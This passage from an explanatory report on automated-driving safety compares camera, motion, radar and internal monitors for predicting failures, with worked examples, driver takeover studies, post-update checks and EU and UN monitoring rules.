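Vehicle motion would have given the latest warning. Gentle acceleration on a highway is ordinary, so speed alone would hardly have raised the risk score. An independent radar could have measured the shrinking gap. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and the rear car starts to accelerate at 1.5 metres per second squared. After four seconds, it is 6 metres per second faster and the gap is 18 metres, so the time to collision is

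18 / 6 = 3 seconds.

A radar check with a three-second limit would warn at that moment. Because the car is still accelerating, it would hit the other one only 2.3 seconds later. A warning at the start of the glare would have come at least 6.3 seconds before impact. (Most real cars with openpilot have a radar, which CARLA did not simulate, so Norden and colleagues note that they might avoid some of these crashes.)

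Warning whenever perception uncertainty is high would also cause many false alarms, since low sun often blinds a camera when the road ahead is clear. A better rule would warn when uncertainty about the vehicle ahead is high *and* the plan is to accelerate, because each condition is common and usually harmless by itself. Kuhn mentions a more general proposal by McAllister and colleagues to pass uncertainty from each module to the next so that the planner can use it, but calls building such systems an open challenge.

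### What shows where

In this table, E marks cells based on an experiment and R marks cells based on reasoning. The E cells come from different systems and tests, so their percentages are not comparable.

| Failure | What shows outside | What shows inside | Earliest likely warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error in a familiar scene | Images may resemble earlier takeovers (R) | Uncertainty stays low, but a probe trained on failures may detect a pattern (R) | Several seconds ahead, if similar failures are on record (R) |
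| Hesitation in complex traffic | Speed and rotation change before takeovers (E) | Detection scores and competing plans may fluctuate (R) | Changes in the plans, ahead of the car's motion (E) |
| Object never detected | Motion stays smooth (R), but an image model found over 81% of missed objects (E) | There is no confidence score for a missing box (R) | When another sensor or an image model detects the object (R) |
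| Unfamiliar surroundings | An autoencoder detected every new hallway (E) | Disagreement between planners revealed 97.5% of crash trajectories (E) | On entering the new surroundings, with a novelty detector (R) |
| Degraded sensor | An image classifier recognised overexposure with 97% accuracy (E) | A steering network flagged all images from a faulty camera (E) | As soon as the image degrades (R) |
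| Sudden event | Dashcam video gave about two seconds' warning of accidents (E) | Nothing until a sensor picks up the hazard (R) | When the hazard becomes visible (R) |
| Fault between modules | Radar would show a shrinking gap (R) | Perception reported high uncertainty in one simulated crash (E) | When uncertainty rises, before the car accelerates (R) |

Motion needs the least access but is the weakest early signal in most rows of the table. Camera images do much better, but often with a model designed for one type of failure. No experiment in the table tested internal and external monitors on the same set of failures sorted by type, and engineers would need such a test to fill in the table properly.

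### Why neither kind of monitor has to win

In theory, additional information can never make the best possible predictor worse. Let *X* be the outside data, *Z* the internal data and *Y* whether a failure follows. If *L* is the loss from a wrong prediction, the lowest average losses satisfy

min E[*L*(*Y*, *g*(*X*, *Z*))] ≤ min E[*L*(*Y*, *h*(*X*))],

where the minimum on the left covers all predictors *g* that use both kinds of data, and the one on the right covers all predictors *h* that use only outside data. This is true because *g* can ignore *Z* and make the same predictions as the best *h*.

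The inequality compares the combination of internal and outside data with outside data alone. It does not cover internal data alone. Real predictors learn from a limited number of examples, which is why adding a latent representation slightly worsened the best planning monitor in the audit by Advani and colleagues. They also trained a model on the latent representation to correct that monitor's errors, and found no clear improvement.

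Many internal monitors also reduce *Z* to a single uncertainty score, which discards most of the information. Suppose a planner has an uncertainty of 0.6 at 100 moments. At 50 of them, it is choosing between two safe lanes, and one failure follows. At the other 50, it cannot determine whether a dark shape is a shadow or a person, and nine failures follow. A monitor that uses only the score would assign a 10% risk to all 100 moments. A monitor that could distinguish the two situations would assign 2% to the lane choice and 18% to the dark shape. The complete internal data would probably be enough to distinguish them, but a camera image might be too.

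Outside data can be sufficient in principle. A driving network calculates its internal state from its sensor inputs, so a predictor with all the same inputs, including past ones, and unlimited ability to learn would gain nothing from *Z*. Real outside predictors have much less. Kuhn's image predictor uses only one camera, while a driving system may also have lidar and several other cameras. Internal signals can then provide information from sensors the predictor lacks, or save it from learning what the driving network has already calculated.

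### Combining two monitors

Whether a second monitor is worth adding depends on which failures it catches that the first one misses. Suppose an outside monitor and an internal one watch the same drives, which contain 100 failures. The outside monitor catches 70 of them and the internal one 60, and 45 failures are caught by both. Together they catch

70 + 60 − 45 = 85 failures.

They also raise 300 and 200 false alarms, of which 50 coincide, so the combination raises 300 + 200 − 50 = 450.

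| When the car warns | Failures caught | False alarms | Correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside monitor alone | 70 | 300 | 19% |
| Internal monitor alone | 60 | 200 | 23% |
| Either monitor | 85 | 450 | 16% |
| Both monitors | 45 | 50 | 47% |

Adding the internal monitor to the external monitor catches 15 more failures and causes 150 more false alarms, or ten for each extra failure caught. That may be worthwhile if missed failures are dangerous and false alarms are only a nuisance. Requiring both monitors to agree removes most of the false alarms but misses more than half the failures, including many that only one approach can detect.

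Engineers should also compare the combination with the outside monitor alone at a lower threshold, not just at its original one, because some of the combination's extra catches may come simply from warning more often. If the outside monitor alone caught 88 failures at 450 false alarms, it would beat the combination, and the internal monitor would be unnecessary. If it caught only 75 at the same number of false alarms, the combination would be clearly better.

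The overlap between the failures two monitors catch matters as much as their individual scores. If all 60 failures caught by the internal monitor were among the 70 caught by the outside monitor, adding the internal monitor would catch nothing new and cause 150 more false alarms. If only 30 failures were caught by both, the two together would catch all 100. Monitors built for different rows of the table above are more likely to catch different failures than two monitors that both detect crowded junctions.

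False alarms also add up as the number of monitors grows. Kuhn's overall design connects five monitors, and any of them can request a takeover. If each wrongly flagged 1% of uneventful moments independently, the combination would flag

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

The increase would be smaller if the false alarms overlapped, but each monitor would still need a stricter threshold than it would need alone.

### Predicting a failure and explaining it

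A risk score of 0.9 can be useful even if nobody knows why it is high, but it does not show engineers what to repair. A signal that predicts a failure well may have nothing to do with its cause. In the BMW recordings, low speed predicts takeovers because cars drive slowly at junctions with difficult traffic, and driving faster would not make those junctions safer.

An outside observer can detect phantom braking but can't always determine its cause. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* describes cars that suddenly brake hard for no obvious reason, which can lead to a rear-end collision. It also notes that a car can behave very differently on the same road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun. An outside observer could record the braking and test whether it happens more often when the sun is low. But even a strong link wouldn't show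 whether the detector had reported an object that wasn't there or the planner had overreacted to a real one. Investigators could use the object list and the planner's logs to find out.

Norden and colleagues carried out both stages of such an investigation on the openpilot crashes. They first sorted the crashes by simulation conditions and found four groups, one for each combination of sun or rain and low or high relative speed between vehicles. Perception appeared to be the main cause. They also had access to openpilot's code, and its debugging output showed that in the sunlight crash the perception software had reported its uncertainty correctly but the planner had used it badly. Only this internal data indicated a problem with the planner. They recommend improving the vision system in bad weather and making the planner more cautious when uncertainty is high.

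Internal alarms can also mislead engineers about the cause of a failure. In that crash, the perception module would have set off the alarm, although its uncertainty estimate was the part that worked. To find the cause, engineers had to trace what happened to the estimate in the planner.

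## Acting on warnings and keeping the predictor valid

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Seven seconds before a junction, a car travelling at 50 km/h is 97 metres away. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it can stop in 48 metres. At 100 km/h, it is 194 metres away and needs 193 metres to stop at the same rate, so seven seconds is only just enough.

| Warning time | Possible response | Cost of a false alarm |
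|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | Brake hard if an independent sensor confirms an obstacle | Possible rear-end collision |
| 2 to 7 seconds | Slow down, widen gaps, tell the driver to watch the road | A slightly slower trip |
| 7 to 30 seconds | Hand over to the driver, call a remote operator or stop safely | A needless takeover, or a stationary car in traffic |
| Over 30 seconds | Announce the end of automated driving or change route | A detour |

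These boundaries are rough and shift with speed and with what the driver is doing. At realistic failure rates most warnings are false, so engineers should set a low threshold for responses that disrupt the drive little, such as widening the gap to the car ahead, and a much higher one for stopping. Driving 2 metres per second slower than the car ahead for five seconds adds 10 metres to the gap.

When a car slows down in response to a warning from a predictor like Kuhn's, which treats low speed as a sign of failure, the lower speed raises the risk score and prolongs the warning. Engineers could avoid this by ending the response after a fixed time unless the camera images still indicate a risk, or by including such slowdowns among the uneventful training drives.

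The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, states that a remote operator "shall not drive" the vehicle. The operator can request a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a safe stop, or, while the car is standing still, confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes. An early warning would therefore mainly give the operator time to study the scene before the car stops. In vehicles with a driver's seat, the same text allows a handover between manual and automated driving only at a standstill.

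### How drivers react when automation ends

In cars that do hand over while moving, it matters how quickly a person can take control. For *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer lent 14 people a Cadillac with Super Cruise for a month each in 2018 and 2019. Super Cruise steers and controls speed on mapped highways while a camera checks that the driver is facing the road. It disengaged 265 times in 5,514 miles, about once every 21 miles, and the researchers analysed 187 of these events.

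Drivers with both hands off the wheel took 2.4 seconds on average to resume steering, and those with at least one hand on it took 1.8 seconds. A seven-second warning would therefore leave the average hands-free driver 4.6 seconds after resuming steering. If smoothing delays the warning by 1.2 seconds, as in the earlier example of a blocked junction, 3.4 seconds remain. However, some drivers need longer than the average, and drivers may resume steering before they understand the traffic.

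Many drivers looked away from the road just as they had to take over. In the five seconds before a disengagement, 83% of glances went to the road and 8% to the instrument cluster. Afterwards, 68% went to the road and 27% to the cluster. Gershon and colleagues think drivers were probably looking for the reason for the disengagement or checking whether the system was still on. A spoken warning that names the reason, such as "roadworks ahead", might keep more drivers' eyes on the road.

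These times are for fairly attentive drivers, because Super Cruise alerts drivers who look away for too long. Someone reading a message has to look up and work out what is happening before steering sensibly. McErlean, Titsworth and colleagues (2021) say in *Method and Apparatus for Method for Predicting Automated Driving System Disengagement*, a General Motors patent application, that drivers can take up to 12 to 15 seconds to re-engage fully in some circumstances, but they cite no evidence. If they are right, seven seconds is too short for a distracted driver, and the car should start slowing down before the driver responds.

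The Super Cruise events were all real disengagements, so they don't show how drivers behave after a series of false warnings. A driver who has looked up fifty times at a clear road will probably be slower to look up at the next warning. Engineers could test this by recording how long drivers take to look up after each warning and checking whether the delay grows with the number of recent false warnings.

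### Warnings based on the route ahead

Many limits of a driving system depend on the road, so a car can announce them much earlier than seven seconds ahead. De Campos, Knauss and colleagues (2024), in *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation*, tested this in a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed under supervision. They treated Pilot Assist as a black box and spent 20 hours recording where it was available on a 60 km route in Sweden. Each road condition then received a coefficient *x* between 0 and 1, based partly on these data and partly on engineering judgement. The score for a stretch of road is

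*A* = 5 × *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ.

Light rain and congested traffic each have a coefficient of 0.83, and a roundabout has a coefficient of 0. An otherwise perfect rural road in light rain scores 4.15, above the standard threshold of 3.76, so the system predicts that automation will be available. Adding congestion lowers the score to 3.44, and the system predicts that automation will be unavailable. The system can also show the driver the condition with the lowest coefficient as the reason for its prediction, and the Super Cruise drivers seemed to be looking for such a reason.

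Seven test drivers then drove for 70 hours on a second route. A display counted down the time left, and the first notice to prepare for manual driving came 30 seconds before the predicted end of automation. Drivers typically switched the assistance off 20 to 25 seconds before it would have become unavailable. This gave them far more time than an unannounced disengagement would have, even though the first estimates of the time left were often wrong by up to 20 seconds in either direction. All seven worked for companies involved in the project and were used to prototypes, so ordinary drivers might respond more slowly.

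Predicted and actual availability agreed almost perfectly, with *F*₁ scores (which weight precision and recall equally) of 0.98 or higher. But De Campos and colleagues had repeatedly corrected the route data during development, and they warn that the result doesn't show how well the method would work on new roads. Predicting availability is also easier than predicting errors. On a dry, well-marked rural road, the score would stay at 5 even if the software lost track of a bus.

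McErlean and colleagues propose a similar warning two to three kilometres ahead, or 72 to 108 seconds at 100 km/h. While the car drives one segment of the route, a processor simulates the driving system on the next, using a model trained on disengagements from across a fleet. The model treats traffic, weather, construction and road segment as separate sequences, so it can also make predictions for a road that no car in the fleet has recorded. If the assistance is off, the system can keep it off for the problematic stretch.

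*Disengagement prediction for vehicles* (2024), a US patent, describes a shorter-range predictor. A neural network receives a top-down picture of the scene, including the positions and speeds of other road users, and estimates the probability that a safety driver will take over. It also estimates which road user would cause the takeover, so the planner can stay farther from that road user. The patent suggests leaving takeovers caused by software or localisation errors out of the training data. This would make the labels cleaner, but other monitors would have to detect those failures.

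A patent or patent application describes an invention and is not evidence that any car on the road uses it. The Swedish prototype did run on public roads, but as a research vehicle.

### Software updates

After a software update, the predictor may keep warning at construction sites that no longer cause trouble and give low risk scores before new kinds of takeover. Both are signs that it is out of date.

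The remedy is to run the old predictor alongside the new software, recording its scores without acting on them. Suppose it used to catch 86% of takeovers but catches only 12 of the first 20 with the new version. If nothing had changed and the takeovers were independent, a result this bad would occur about 0.4% of the time. Twenty takeovers are therefore enough to detect a large decline, but not a small one. Engineers can then retrain the predictor on recordings from the new version and reset the threshold. Until they have enough recordings, physical checks such as time to collision are a safer basis for automatic responses.

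### New cities

When a car moves to a new city, a rise in false alarms is usually the first measurable sign that the predictor has become less reliable, because uneventful driving is plentiful and takeovers are rare. Ten hours of driving contain 3,600 ten-second windows. If the share of flagged windows rises from 15% to 25%, engineers will notice within days, whereas a drop in the share of failures caught could take months to detect. The motion-based predictor is likely to have this problem in a city with slower traffic, which would raise its scores everywhere.

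A low alarm rate is less reassuring in a new city, because the predictor may not recognise local dangers. A novelty detector is a useful second check. Retraining should mix recent local drives with the older recordings, which contain rare failures that may not have happened there yet.

### When acting on warnings changes the labels

Suppose 100 failures would occur in a month without intervention, and the predictor flags 86 of them. The car slows down at every warning, which prevents 70 of the flagged failures. The log then contains 30 takeovers, of which the predictor flagged 16 and missed 14. Its apparent detection rate is 16 / 30 = 53%, although it still detects 86% of the dangerous situations.

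Retraining makes this worse if the 70 prevented failures enter the data as successes. The new predictor learns that these scenes are harmless and stops warning about them, so the failures return. A fall in both takeovers and the detection rate is a typical sign, but a real decline in the predictor can look similar.

Alerts to a driver can distort the data in the opposite direction. If a driver takes over because of a false alarm, the disengagement seems to confirm the warning. Takeovers that cluster a few seconds after alerts, with no visible hazard, suggest that this is happening.

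Engineers should at least record every response and exclude the affected drives from the "success" class. To learn what would have happened, they can have the car ignore a random selection of low-risk warnings, with a safety driver ready to step in. If the car ignores one warning in ten, each failure that follows counts as ten. In the example, ignoring a tenth of all warnings would let about nine of the 86 failures develop, and an estimate based on nine events has a 95% margin of error of about two-thirds in either direction. In practice the number would be smaller, because nobody should deliberately ignore the most serious warnings. The sample therefore excludes those warnings, and simulation is the better source of labels for them.

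### Searching for scenarios the monitor misses

Simulation can also find new failures before a car encounters them on the road. *EvoEye* chooses what to simulate next based on its monitor's mistakes. The monitor predicts collisions up to three seconds ahead for Baidu's Apollo driving system. It reads internal messages from the perception, prediction, planning and control modules, so it needs more access than a camera and a motion sensor provide.

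The researchers trained a first version on six hours of simulated driving in each of two settings, a highway where other cars cut in and a junction without traffic lights for turning cars. For each simulated run, they then calculated the monitor's average error,

error = (1 / *n*) Σ |*ŷ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|,

where *ŷ*ᵢ is the risk score at moment *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if a collision follows within three seconds and 0 otherwise. Scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 just before a collision give errors of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. False alarms add to the average too, so the search also finds harmless scenes that the monitor misjudges.

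The program picks an earlier run at random and looks at the errors of similar runs. If they are high or vary a lot, it is more likely to try a small variation, such as a different speed for one of the cars. Otherwise it tends to draw a completely new scenario. After every 20 runs it retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors. Six more hours of simulation gave these shares of dangerous moments flagged, with thresholds chosen for a false positive rate of about 5%:

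| Extra training data | Highway | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Random scenarios | 42.6% | 69.5% |
| Search for collisions | 39.9% | 65.8% |
| Search for the monitor's errors | 56.4% | 75.0% |

More data alone did not help. On the highway, adding random scenarios or extra collisions made the monitor worse, although some of this could be chance because that test set had only 25 collisions. Retraining on scenarios from the search for errors also worked best for catching dangerous moments that the first version had missed. It caught 31% of them on the highway and 48% at the junction, compared with 14% and 39% after retraining on random scenarios, so part of the gain came from retraining alone.

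The first version gave a median warning time of 4.2 seconds on the highway and 2.8 seconds at the junction. It detected all 25 highway collisions, but the reported precision of 37.3% implies that it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 harmless runs. Those runs lasted about 20 seconds each, so a car that braked at every alarm would hardly be usable.

The same search could in principle improve a model-agnostic predictor if the simulator produces realistic camera images and the predictor learns from failures. When the researchers applied the search to an autoencoder trained only on collision-free driving, its performance barely changed.

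### What the rules on in-service monitoring require

The European Commission regulation defines in-service monitoring as collecting data "to get evidence on the in-service safety performance" of the driving system, and in-service reporting as giving such evidence to the authorities. Both definitions concern how safely the vehicles have performed, and neither mentions predicting a failure during a drive. However, manufacturers must describe the conditions that trigger a request to a remote operator, so a company that used a risk score to trigger these requests would presumably have to explain the score to the approval authority.

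The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). They take effect in January 2027, according to a summary published with the article. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must continuously monitor and report performance so that others can assess the vehicles' safety on real roads. They must also have an audited safety management system covering the driving system's whole life.

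The rules consist of a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) numbers 185, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The summary of the Global Technical Regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists monitoring and reporting after deployment but no duty to predict failures, though the full text may contain one. The older UN rules for automated lane keeping already require manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones. A 2026 proposal described by GlobalAutoRegs would give authorities 14 days to share information on remedial action with each other.

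On 2 October 2026, the European Commission proposed further changes to the new UN rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the changes include an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would be especially relevant to software updates, because one faulty version can reach every car at about the same time.
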